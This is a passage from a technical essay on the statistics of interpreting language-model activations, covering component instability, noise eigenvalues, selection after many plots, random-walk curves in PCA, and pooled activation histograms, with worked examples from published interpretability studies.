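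These formulas count independent samples, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. They come from the same text, and often from the same sentence. For data in sequence, Quadrelli and colleagues replace N with

N(1 − r²)/(1 + r²),

where r is the correlation between one sample and the next. If r were 0.8, then 1,000 tokens would count as about 220, and the error of the eigenvalue 5.0 would double to 0.48. Even this may be too optimistic for language, because all the tokens of a text share its topic and style, however far apart they are. The number of texts is a safer value for N.

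Climate modellers run the same simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions, so their data can show how often components swap places. Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, examined two pressure patterns over the Southern Hemisphere. In the reference data, which combine observations with a weather model, these are PC2 and PC3, and their variance shares differ by only about one percentage point. Across 17 sets of simulations, the patterns swapped places in 0% to 93% of runs, and in 12 of the sets they swapped more than half the time. Sampling error alone should reverse a near-tied pair in at most about half of the runs, so the highest figures probably mean that some climate models rank the two patterns differently. Subtracting the average of all runs, which represents the response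 to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, lowered the range to 0–67%.

Components with similar eigenvalues are still usable as a group. Gille's *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions* recommends treating two such components as a coupled pair. The plane they span can be stable even if neither direction is. For the same reason, a pair grid should not split such a group. If PC5, PC6 and PC7 have similar eigenvalues, the grid should include all three or none.

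A bootstrap shows which groups are stable. Draw a new sample of texts from the original ones, with replacement, so that some texts appear twice and others not at all. Refit PCA, and repeat this a few hundred times. To compare two fits, put the k components of each fit into the columns of tables V and W and compute

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of VᵀW) / k.

The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same space, and 0 if they are perpendicular. If two components rotate by 40 degrees within their plane, each has an overlap of only 0.59 with its earlier version, but the plane still has an overlap of 1. Resampling whole texts rather than single tokens accounts for the dependence between neighbouring tokens. Nguyen and Holmes describe a version for plots, which rotates each bootstrap plot to match the original as closely as possible and then checks how far the individual points have moved.

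Signs are easy to fix by flipping any component that has a negative dot product with its counterpart in a reference fit. Another option is to fit PCA once and project all later samples onto the same components, which prevents both swaps and sign flips. Shields and colleagues describe a similar practice in climate research. Fixed components can miss a pattern that exists only in the new data, so it helps to check how much of the new variance they still explain. This method also requires shared coordinates, which two separately trained networks don't normally have.

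### Components that come from noise

PCA always returns components, even for data that contain nothing but noise. Take n points with d coordinates, each coordinate being independent noise with variance 1. Every direction then has a true variance of 1. When n and d are both large, though, the largest eigenvalue of the sample's covariance matrix is close to

(1 + √γ)², where γ = d/n.

With 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 points, γ is 4 and the largest eigenvalue is about 9. There are so many directions that PCA can find one along which the points happen to be spread three times as widely as their true distribution. The other non-zero eigenvalues decline gradually to about 1, so the top few could easily be mistaken for real structure.

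A real pattern has to stand out from these components. Suppose it raises the variance along one direction from 1 to 1 + β. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls β the signal-to-noise ratio. PC1 picks up the pattern only if β is above √γ, a threshold known as the BBP phase transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) explains that, roughly, the signal becomes visible when its eigenvalue exceeds those of the noise. Below the threshold, PC1 is almost perpendicular to the true direction (*Sparse PCA*, 2024), so examining it more closely won't reveal the pattern.

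Above the threshold, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives these limits for PC1's eigenvalue and for the squared cosine of the angle between PC1 and the true direction:

eigenvalue = (1 + β)(1 + γ/β)

squared cosine = (1 − γ/β²) / (1 + γ/β).

The table applies both formulas to 4,096 coordinates.

| Excess variance β | Eigenvalue, 1,024 points | Squared cosine, 1,024 points | Eigenvalue, 102,400 points | Squared cosine, 102,400 points |
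|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 5.1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 0.69 | 11.0 | 1.00 |

With 1,024 points and β = 4, PC1 has twice the variance of the true direction and is about 52 degrees away from it. A hundred times as many points nearly eliminates both errors. Pure noise is therefore a minor concern in surveys of millions of tokens from many texts, at least for the leading components, but a much greater one in studies with a few dozen prompts. For 85 prompts, the number in Lee's study of paradoxes, and 4,096 coordinates, the largest noise eigenvalue would be about 63.

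The formula (1 + √γ)² is not a reliable cutoff for real activations on its own, because it assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction. Nguyen and Holmes also advise against relying on this theory unless the data have thousands of samples and thousands of coordinates.

A permutation test makes fewer assumptions. It shuffles each column of the data table separately, which keeps each coordinate's values but destroys the correlations between coordinates. The test runs PCA on many shuffled tables and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is higher than, say, 95% of those with the same rank in the shuffled tables. In a climate example from R-bloggers' *PCA / EOF for data with missing values*, a permutation test of this general kind kept 18 components of air-pressure data, and a separate criterion based on reconstruction error gave 19.

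The result of this test depends on the choice of axes. In a large sample with the covariance matrix of the earlier worked example, shuffling reduces the largest eigenvalue from 9 to about 5, so PC1 passes easily. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which removes the correlation, shuffling changes almost nothing and PC1 fails. A component that lies along a single coordinate can therefore fail no matter how large it is. Shuffling single tokens also removes the similarity between neighbouring tokens, which makes the noise eigenvalues too small and lets too many components pass. Using one token per text avoids this.

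### Choosing a plot after looking at many

A full pair grid of 50 components has 1,225 panels. If we call a panel striking when only 1% of panels without a real pattern would look as good, about 12 will be striking on average even if none contains a real pattern. This average holds even though the panels share components and so are not independent. A grid of six components has 15 panels and would produce a false alarm only about one time in seven. Trying several ways of colouring the points multiplies the opportunities for false alarms.

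*Language Model-Based Paired Variational Autoencoders for Robotic Language Learning* (Özdemir, Kerzel and colleagues, 2022) is unusually open about how the plotted components were chosen. The researchers trained a network to translate between the movements of a simulated robot and descriptions such as "push blue slowly". They then ran PCA on the network's internal vectors for 36 descriptions and 144 actions, and plotted PC1, which separated slow from fast, along with PC3 and PC6. A footnote explains that PC2 to PC6 had very similar variance shares, and that the researchers chose PC3 and PC6 because these best separated the colours and the verbs, respectively.

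With PC1 fixed, there were ten pairs to choose from, far too few to explain a clean separation by luck. If 36 descriptions, 12 for each of three verbs, had random scores, the chance that the verbs would form three unbroken blocks along a line is about 1 in 560 trillion. The choice does raise doubts about what the individual axes mean. PC2 to PC6 are nearly tied, so in another sample the colours might spread over several of them. Six colours can also take up as many as five dimensions, and three verbs can take up two. It is safer to say that the space of PC2 to PC6 contains colour and verb than that PC3 is colour. Özdemir and colleagues also report looking along all the major components for the object's position, left or right, and not finding it. Reporting failed searches is useful because it shows readers how much the researchers tried.

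Engels and colleagues ran a much larger search. They grouped the learned directions of SAEs into clusters of similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results on principal components. Michaud later described looking through 500 such plots for GPT-2 and listed 12 clusters that might have interesting structure. Of about 2,000 clusters from Mistral 7B, only those for the days of the week and the months of the year seemed clearly interesting.

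If 1% of meaningless clusters looked striking, 500 plots would contain about five of them, so some of the 12 could be accidents. For example, Michaud lists a direction for left versus right only as "possible". The circle of months is much less likely to be an accident, because twelve points placed around a circle at random would be in calendar order, in either direction, only about once in 20 million times. A pattern that matches such a specific expectation can be convincing even after a very large search.

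It is less clear what the small number of finds means. Michaud acknowledged that the methods, the SAEs or the models might have been too limited, or that the geometry might not be obvious in PCA plots. By contrast, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes curved structure as abundant.

Engels and colleagues also scored the GPT-2 clusters automatically. One measure was the mutual information between two coordinates, minimised over all rotations of the plane. It stays high for a circle but is zero for a normal distribution, whose coordinates become independent after a suitable rotation. The other measured how many points could fit in a narrow band across the plane. Out of 1,000 clusters, the combined score ranked the days 9th, the months 28th and the years of the century 15th. Another way of combining the two measures moved the months down to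 105th, so it is still necessary to look at the plots. The scores came only from the planes of PCs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, which are four of the ten pairs among five components, so they could have missed a circle in PC2 and PC5.

Searching over all directions, rather than pairs of components, makes false patterns much easier to find. Statisticians call this projection pursuit when the goal is to find an interesting view of the data, usually one that is far from a normal distribution. With at least as many coordinates as points, there is generally a direction that gives the points any chosen set of scores. For example, 1,024 random activations with 4,096 coordinates have a direction along which half score exactly 1 and the other half exactly −1. With more points than coordinates, one can no longer choose every score exactly, but one can often still separate groups. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026),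 in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, recount a classic result that random normal data almost always have a direction separating any two groups chosen in advance, up to a limit of two points per coordinate, or about 8,192 points in this example.

Huang and colleagues derive the score distributions that a broad class of algorithms, including common gradient-based methods, can produce from pure noise when the numbers of points and coordinates are comparable. They suggest that only distributions outside this set are evidence of real structure. When there are far more points than coordinates, every direction in normal noise gives a nearly normal histogram, so collecting more data also helps. Searching within a few leading components also reduces the chance of finding accidental shapes. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) studies how the size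 of the searched space affects the results in finite samples.

A permutation test can account for the search if each shuffle repeats the whole search. To test whether a label such as sentiment separates the points, one can shuffle the labels among the texts, score all 1,225 panels, and record only the best score. After 1,000 shuffles, the best real panel is significant at the 1% level if it beats at least 99% of the recorded scores. Testing for shapes without labels, such as circles, requires a null model instead. A simple choice is to draw independent normal values for each component, with the same variance as the real one, and search the resulting panels in the same way.

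Confirmation on held-out data is simpler, and it works even if the researcher chose the panel by eye. The researcher sets aside half of the texts before looking at any data. Splitting by text keeps all the tokens from one text in the same half. The researcher uses the first half to fit PCA, choose a panel and write down the pattern it seems to show, then projects the second half onto the same directions without refitting, since a new fit could swap or rotate them. If 12 panels in the first half are selected for patterns that arose by chance, a test at the 1% level on the second half should pass an average of only 0.12 of them.

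## Curves that appear when the data have an order

Activations often come in a sequence, ordered by layer, by token position or, for the same input, by stage of training. PCA plots of such sequences tend to show smooth curves, such as arches, S-shapes and loops. A purely random sequence gives the same curves if each point stays close to the one before it, so the curves alone don't establish that, for example, one process grows steadily with depth while another peaks in the middle layers and fades.

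Three points in order, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), are enough to show why. The two steps between them are equal in length and at right angles. After centring, the scores of the three points are −0.71, 0 and 0.71 on PC1, and −0.24, 0.47 and −0.24 on PC2. PC1 runs from the first point to the last, and PC2 separates the middle from the ends, so the plot is a small arch. Any two equal steps at right angles give an arch of this shape. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random steps are almost always nearly at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 0.016.

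### The components of a random walk

A random walk adds a new random step at each time t:

x(t) = x(t−1) + step(t).

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived what PCA does to a random walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. The steps of such a walk are nearly perpendicular, so if each has a length of about 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives a squared distance of about |s − t| between the points at times s and t. These distances determine the shape of the path up to a rotation or reflection, so PCA returns practically the same picture for every walk, even though the steps are random.

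To find the components of a walk with n points, take the n-by-n table of dot products between the centred points. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as XᵀX. Subtracting each point from the next one recovers the steps, which makes the inverse of this table very simple (setting aside the one direction that centring removes). Except at the corners, the inverse has 2 on the diagonal, −1 next to the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the cosine c(t) = cos(πkt/n) by it gives

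−c(t−1) + 2c(t) − c(t+1) = 2(1 − cos(πk/n)) · c(t).

So the cosines are eigenvectors, up to a small correction at the two ends. The eigenvalues of the original table are the reciprocals of the factors on the right:

λ(k) = 1 / [2(1 − cos(πk/n))] ≈ n²/(π²k²).

All the eigenvalues together add up to about n²/6. Dividing by this sum gives the first of the two main results:

variance share of component k = 6/(π²k²)

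score on component k at time t ∝ (1/k) · cos(πkt/n).

The first three components have about 61%, 15% and 7% of a random walk's variance, and the first 12 have 95%. These shares do not depend on the number of steps or dimensions once both are large. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the formulas very closely matched a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The shares are also similar for short walks. With 13 points, as for an embedding followed by 12 blocks, the first two components have 61% and 16%.

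Plotting one cosine against another of a different frequency gives a Lissajous curve. If θ = πt/n, which runs from 0 to π over the walk, and both axes are scaled to the same height, the shape depends only on which two components are plotted.

| Components | Equation | Shape | Tempting but unfounded reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | y = 2x² − 1 | Parabola | The middle is a distinct phase |
| 1 and 3 | y = 4x³ − 3x | Cubic with two turns | The process reverses twice |
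| 2 and 3 | x = cos 2θ, y = cos 3θ | Curve that crosses itself once | The process returns to an earlier state |
| 2 and 4 | y = 2x² − 1 | Parabola traced there and back | The second half undoes the first |

The curve for components 2 and 3 crosses itself where the walk is one-sixth and five-sixths complete. These two points coincide in the plot, but in the full space the squared distance between them is two-thirds of the squared distance between the start and the end. Nearly all of the difference between them is along PC1, which the plot doesn't show.

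### Drift, pull and training

Real sequences are rarely pure random walks, but many kinds of departure produce the same curves. If the steps have a common drift, PC1 follows that drift in a long walk and the later components behave as before. Over 1,000 steps, a drift of only 4.5% of the step length adds as much variance as the random movement does, which raises PC1's share of the total from 61% to about 80%. Momentum, which makes each step continue part of the previous one, does not change the components' shares in a very long walk.

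A pull towards a fixed point can destroy the curves. In the process

x(t) = (1 − α) · x(t−1) + step(t),

the walk moves away from the origin for roughly 1/[α(2 − α)] steps and then wanders at a nearly constant distance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps with different values of α. The plots looked almost exactly like those of a random walk at α = 0.0001, began to deviate at 0.001, and were unrecognisable at 0.1. If neighbouring tokens in a text had a correlation of 0.8, α would be 0.2 and the memory of the process would last about three tokens. The activations along a single text may therefore form no clean curve, even though neighbours are clearly related.

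Training is closer to a random walk because each update adds a small change to the weights. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the roughly 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, during training and projected them onto 30,000 random directions to make PCA feasible. The plots for 1,500 steps in the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk, although PC1 had a larger share of the variance than in a pure walk, which suggests a steady drift. The network still learned to classify 71% of its validation images correctly, so a plot that resembles a random walk's doesn't rule out systematic change.

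A turning point in PC2 does not by itself show a transition between stages, though people tend to read it that way. In a random walk with equal steps, PC2 turns back halfway through. PCA can also locate a real change of stage. If a process moves in one direction for 30 steps and then in a perpendicular direction for 70 steps of the same length, PC2 turns exactly where the direction changes, after step 30. A turn far from the midpoint is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it isn't proof of a change of stage, because a random walk with larger steps at the beginning also turns early.

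*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) handles the problem well. The researchers applied PCA to the outputs of transformers at many points in training. They knew that turning points could be Lissajous artefacts. They interpreted the trend in their own turning points only because it agreed with a separate measurement, the models' loss on data unlike the training data.

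### Smooth and shifted data

The curves can also appear without random steps. If the similarity between two points depends only on how far apart they are in the sequence, the table of dot products is nearly constant along each diagonal, and its eigenvectors are approximately waves, as they were for the walk. Shinn described the consequences for neuroscience in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), showing that PCA can return oscillating components for smooth data that contain no oscillation. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording compare this to an old result about natural images, whose principal components are also waves, and warn that very different datasets can therefore have similar components.

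Shifts in time have a related effect. Suppose that many neurons respond to the same signal z(t), but neuron i does so with strength a(i) and a small shift τ(i). As *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains, its response is then approximately

a(i) · z(t) + a(i) · τ(i) · z′(t),

where z′ is the signal's rate of change. One signal has turned into two components, the signal and its rate of change. If the signal is a single bell-shaped bump, plotting one component against the other gives a loop, which could easily pass for a cycle. The same thing could happen in a language model if many coordinates responded to one event at slightly different layers or token positions.

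The order does not have to be time. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* found wave-shaped leading components, and horseshoes in the plots, in both simulated data and measurements of gene activity in single cells from human embryos. PCA ignores the order of the rows in a table, so the horseshoe can appear even if the researcher has not sorted the cells or does not know that they have an order. Any property that varies gradually across texts, such as length or reading level, could therefore bend an apparently unordered cloud of activations into an arch.

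### Paths through the layers

The residual stream is a running sum, so a natural null model for it is a random walk, in which each layer adds an unrelated vector. This model already predicts a smooth path with the layers in order. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) projected the activations of each prompt's last token, at every layer of three instruction-tuned models, onto principal components. It presents the resulting smooth curves, ordered by depth, as a new discovery about the residual stream. Since a random walk would produce similar curves, smoothness and order alone are weak evidence of anything the models learned.

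The ICLR Blogposts survey also found a clear progression through the layers. Its passages were as long as the models accept, 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,048 for LLaMa. (The article names the model as GPT-2 Large but numbers its blocks from 0 to 11, which fits the smallest GPT-2.)

The survey used unit vectors, uncentred components and averages for these plots, but none of these choices rules out a random walk. If a walk starts at the origin and its points are scaled to unit length, the cosine between an earlier point s and a later point t is √(s/t). This gives 0.98 for points 20 and 21 and 0.22 for points 1 and 20, so neighbours stay close together and the order is preserved. Without centring, the components of an unscaled walk follow sine curves instead of cosine curves, and the first three have shares of 81%, 9% and 3%, but the curves are still smooth. Averaging over passages can also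 leave a walk, because it removes what is particular to each text and keeps the average vector that each block adds to all of them. If these average vectors point in unrelated directions, their running sum is a random walk.

A better null model keeps more of the real data by randomizing only the direction of each block's average update and preserving its length and place in the order. Adding these updates to the real average embedding gives an artificial path, which then goes through the same scaling and PCA as the real one. Repeating this 1,000 times shows whether the real path has an unusual PC1 share or turning point. Keeping the lengths in order matters because a few large late steps can change the shape of a walk considerably, and the ICLR Blogposts survey found that activations gradually become longer through the layers and much longer in the last block.

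*Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing text into fewer tokens, used a null model of this kind. It compared the number of components needed for 99% of the variance in each trajectory with the number needed for random walks with the same step lengths in shuffled order. For a model with 135 million parameters, the real trajectories needed 13.1 components on average and the random walks 14.7. For one with 360 million, the averages were 15.3 and 18.3. The low dimensionality of these trajectories was therefore mostly what a random walk would give. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the real trajectories needed more components than the random walks, 82.8 compared with 51.3. Because the step lengths were shuffled, some of the differences could come from steps that grow or shrink over time.

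Changing the path while the model runs gives more direct evidence than plotting the undisturbed path. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved the residual stream to other points in the space of the leading components and followed it through the remaining layers. If each block added a fixed vector regardless of its input, the displacement would stay the same to the end. After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, however, the activations tended to return towards their usual path. Displacing the starting point gave widely varying results, and the activations often ended far from that path. The recovery from the middle layers suggests that later blocks respond to the displacement and partly correct it.

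Another way to avoid the problem is to measure in the full activation space instead of on the plot. *Representations in Motion* (2026) calculates all its angles and rotations this way, and includes a PCA plot for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only as illustration.

### Attention and MLP outputs

The separation between attention outputs and MLP outputs in the ICLR Blogposts survey needs a different null model. These outputs are the steps of the walk, not its running sum, so the argument about smooth curves does not apply to them. A suitable null model would show whether unrelated modules could fall into two regions by chance.

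The survey counted blocks 6 to 27 of LLaMa as its middle blocks, which makes 22 attention modules and 22 MLPs. If the outputs of each module formed one compact cluster at a random place in the plot, the chance that a straight line could separate the attention clusters from the MLP clusters would be below one in a billion. This is because a straight line can divide 44 points in a plane into two labelled groups in at most 1,894 ways, while there are about 2.1 trillion ways to label half of the points as attention and half as MLP. For GPT-2, with seven middle blocks and 14 modules, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 5%, which is much less convincing.

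The calculation treats the modules as independent, but neighbouring blocks may well have similar outputs, which would make a chance split more likely. Even so, the separation in LLaMa looks like a real property of the model. It appeared in the survey both with and without scaling to unit length, so differences in length cannot fully explain it. It is unclear what the difference between the modules does. It could be as simple as a constant vector that most attention modules add and most MLPs do not.

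### Token positions in GPT-2 and LLaMa

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position in the text, which it adds to the token's embedding before the first block. The ICLR Blogposts survey credits Scherlis (2022) and Yedidia (2023) with showing that these vectors form a kind of helix. The survey uses 15 plots of token positions to check whether the helix persists in the middle blocks. Every panel for GPT-2 contained a clear pattern, which the researchers took as a sign that the pattern has many dimensions.

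A random walk would also produce a clear curve in all 15 panels. Its sixth component has only 1.7% of the variance but is as clean a cosine as the first. So we can't tell a helix from a random walk by counting the panels that show a pattern.

The frequencies of the waves can distinguish a helix from a simple random walk. In a random walk, component k completes k/2 cycles from start to end, so no two components have the same frequency. A helix needs two components with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, so that they trace a circle together, and a third that moves steadily along the axis. A circle that the positions go around several times would therefore be strong evidence against a simple walk. One can check this by fitting a wave to the scores on each component and comparing the frequencies. GPT-2 also allows a more direct check because its position vectors are a table in the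 model's weights. Anyone can examine them without running text through the model, so a helix found in the table could not come from the passages.

LLaMa has no such table. It uses rotary encodings, which rotate some of the vectors inside each attention head by an angle that depends on the token's position. In the survey's panels for the earlier components, the first positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones. The panels for the later components showed only a cloud, with no visible pattern.

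A running average would produce much the same picture. An attention head takes a weighted average over the tokens so far, and the average of t independent vectors of length 1 lies about 1/√t from its long-run value. This distance is 1 at the first position, 0.1 at position 100 and 0.02 at position 2,048. The early positions would be spread out and the later ones would bunch together, even if no component of the model represented position. The survey mentions this convergence and says that its plots cannot separate it from the effect of the rotary encodings. Averaging could therefore explain the LLaMa pattern, though not the one in GPT-2's learned position vectors.

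### Character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some curves have much stronger support because researchers also tested whether the model uses them. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this well, the model has to track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives tokens rather than characters. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

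The researchers then averaged the residual stream after an early layer over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 average activations. Six principal components contained 95% of their variance. Projected onto the first three, the averages formed a curve that resembled a helix.

The 95% figure is only slightly higher than the roughly 91% of the variance that six components of a random walk with 150 points would contain. Gurnee and colleagues themselves show that the shape isn't very specific either. They projected points on a circle, each similar only to its close neighbours, onto a few dimensions, and the resulting curve had the same kind of ripples. When they replaced the principal components of the real curve with an equal number of fixed waves, the waves explained at most 10% less variance.

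However, a random walk is not quite the right null model for these averages, because each one comes from a different set of tokens, not from adding a step to the previous average. If the activations were unrelated to the character count, the 150 averages would differ only by noise and wouldn't form a curve. The curve is evidence that the activations depend on the count, or on something that changes with it, such as the number of tokens since the last break.

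The researchers removed the leading components of the averages from the activations in one early layer, and compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size. Removing the leading components made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but changed them little otherwise. A general disturbance to the model would not have affected line breaks so selectively.

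The second intervention changed the count instead of removing it. The researchers tested it on a single prompt, in which the current line had 42 characters. They subtracted the average activation for the real count and added the average for another, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they restricted the change to the six-dimensional subspace. They tried a range of substituted counts, so the result does not depend on one particular substitution.

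According to the study, the model compares this curve with a second one, for line width, to detect the end of a line. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. Each head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. Several such heads respond at different distances from the end, and their combined outputs locate it more precisely than any one head could. A count encoded along a straight line could not support this comparison, because a linear operation on a single dimension can stretch or shift the line but not rotate it.

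Gurnee and colleagues tested this account on new inputs. They had noticed that the counting heads sometimes attended to the string "@@", which appears in records of changes to computer code. If these heads really measure the line, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disrupt the count. It did, and it also disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. They then tested 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, but a few, mostly from code, had a strong one. The strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

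### Curves for the mean and spread of numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found similar curves for a more abstract property. They gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. In one series, the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the standard deviation at 100. In a second, they kept the mean at 500 and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200. On the leading components of layer 14, each series formed a smooth curve, and the two curves were perpendicular.

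With only nine means, we would expect almost any gradual change to produce an arch, so the researchers needed evidence beyond the plot. They trained probes to tell the nine means apart and tested them on the 20% of the data they had set aside. Accuracy was 87% at the first layer and 99% at the last, compared with 11% for guessing. This held-out accuracy shows that the activations contain reliable information about the mean, but not that the curve is real, because probes could also separate nine groups along a straight line.

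The evidence for curvature comes from steering, which means changing activations while the model runs to change its output. Sarfati and colleagues started with activations for a mean of 300 and tried to make the model predict numbers with a mean of 500. The first method moved the activations along a straight line towards the average activation for a mean of 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the spread of the predictions had become much too large. The second method moved the activations along a smooth curve fitted through the average activations of the groups. The mean changed as intended, and the standard deviation stayed much closer to 100. If the averages lay on a straight line, the two methods would have given the same result.

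The comparison somewhat favours the curve, because the curve is fitted through all nine averages, including the one for 500, which is the target, while the straight line uses only the averages for 300 and 700. Fitting the curve without the group for 500 would be a stricter test.

The researchers also switched the source of the numbers in the middle of a list, from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The predicted mean adjusted quickly. The predicted spread grew, then took about 300 tokens to return to its proper value, and the activations took a matching detour between the two regions of the plot. A random walk would not be expected to produce this particular detour, and the model's output is a check that doesn't depend on PCA.

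These results come from small models and from lists of numbers whose mean and standard deviation are known exactly. Even in this setting, the two curves were not enough to describe the activations in general. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activations for new combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the displacements along the two curves. The predictions did not match the real averages, probably because the two properties interact.

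## What histograms of activations show and hide

Histograms ignore the order of the activations, so they can't produce the misleading curves that appear in PCA plots. But very different kinds of data can produce the same smooth histogram with a single peak.

### Pooled histograms of GPT-2 and Pythia

*Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a January 2023 survey by the AI safety company Conjecture, includes pooled histograms of the residual stream at an early and a later block of GPT2-medium. Both looked nearly Gaussian, apart from a few extreme outliers. In the smallest GPT-2, the outliers were in the same two coordinates, one positive and one negative, for every token and block shown. Setting them to zero made the model's predictions much worse.

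The researchers attributed the shape partly to the central limit theorem, under which a sum of many small, independent contributions is approximately Gaussian. They were puzzled that a network could preserve detailed information despite so much mixing.

Several readers objected in the comments. One fitted curves to the published plots and found that exponential decay matched some of them better than a Gaussian did. Another had seen tails that shrink at a rate between e^(−x²), as in a Gaussian, and e^(−x), usually closer to e^(−x). This suggested a logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, so very large values are more common. A third proposed a mixture of many Gaussians, one for each kind of input.

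Conjecture largely accepted the correction a month later. Its *Basic facts about language models during training* placed GPT-2's activations between the Gaussian and the logistic distribution. It also examined the Pythia models at many points in training and found that the residual stream started out roughly Gaussian and became logistic within the first few thousand of about 140,000 steps. The largest outliers were too extreme even for a logistic distribution.

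In late 2024, another researcher fitted a longer list of distributions to activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, wrote 24,000 sentences, 200 for each combination of ten subjects and twelve attributes, such as a tone or a language. The researcher ran them through three GPT-2 models and three Pythia models and pooled the activations separately for each layer and combination. In the Pythia models, the logistic distribution or a close relative fitted best in 85% of cases. In the GPT-2 models, Student's t, which can have still heavier tails, fitted best in 37% of cases. Many histograms also had small side peaks, which were clearest for Japanese sentences. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the values formed two almost symmetrical peaks.

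Descriptions of newer models also disagree. *Expected Attention* (2025) finds the values that enter the MLPs of several models close to Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. It cites earlier work that found sharper peaks and heavier tails inside the modules. According to *RDQ* (2026), which proposes a way to store language models in fewer bits, 27 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B fail a test for normality, and one has two peaks. (The paper lists six layers that pass, which would leave only 26.)

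The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the result of a normality test depends heavily on the sample size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in *RDQ* finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of a Gaussian. With n independent values, it rejects the Gaussian at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about

1.36/√n.

The cumulative distributions of a logistic and a Gaussian with the same variance differ by at most 0.023. With 1,000 values, the 5% cutoff for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is 0.043, so the test would usually miss this difference. With a million values, the cutoff is 0.0014, and the test would reject a Gaussian fit because of differences far too small to see in a plot. A layer's activations can therefore fail the test and still be close to Gaussian for most purposes.

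### Mixing coordinates with different spreads

A pooled histogram can have heavy tails even if none of the individual coordinates do. The usual measure of tail weight is kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian of any width and 4.2 for a logistic distribution.

Suppose that every coordinate is exactly Gaussian with mean 0, but half of them have a standard deviation of 1 and half have 3. The average variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The average fourth power of a Gaussian is 3σ⁴, which is 3 for the narrow coordinates and 243 for the wide ones, or 123 on average. The pooled kurtosis is

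123/5² = 4.92.

The pool has a higher kurtosis than the logistic distribution, although none of the coordinates has heavy tails. More generally, if v is the variance of a coordinate, the pooled kurtosis is

3 × (average of v²) / (average of v)²,

which is above 3 whenever the variances differ.

The logistic distribution and Student's t are both mixtures of Gaussians with the same mean and different widths, so the pooled activations could fit a logistic perfectly even if every coordinate were Gaussian. The 85% figure for Pythia describes the pool well, but it is weak evidence about the shape of any one coordinate, and weaker evidence about how the model represents information.

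The table compares several distributions that have the same variance, using σ for the overall standard deviation.

| Distribution | Kurtosis | Values beyond 5σ, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 0.6 |
| Half with spread 1, half with spread 3 | 4.92 | 97 |
| Logistic | 4.2 | 230 |
| Laplace (two exponential tails) | 6 | 850 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 1,330 |

The two-width mixture has a higher kurtosis than the logistic distribution but fewer than half as many values beyond 5σ. Kurtosis alone cannot describe the whole tail, so it helps to count the extreme values as well.

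One can test whether the heavy tails come from the coordinates' different widths by centring each coordinate and dividing it by its standard deviation before pooling. If the tails remain, some coordinates have heavy tails themselves, or some tokens have much longer activation vectors than others.

*Sliding Networks* (2026) rules out the second possibility by computing the shape separately for each activation in a small transformer, using eight texts and two token positions. After 4,500 training updates, the residual stream after the first block had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of about −0.12. This is indistinguishable from a Gaussian, since the sampling error with 768 coordinates is about 0.18. The inputs to the hidden units of the first block's MLP had an excess kurtosis between 29 and 79, compared with 0.5 in the typical block. The values inside a module can therefore be very uneven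 even when the residual stream is nearly Gaussian.

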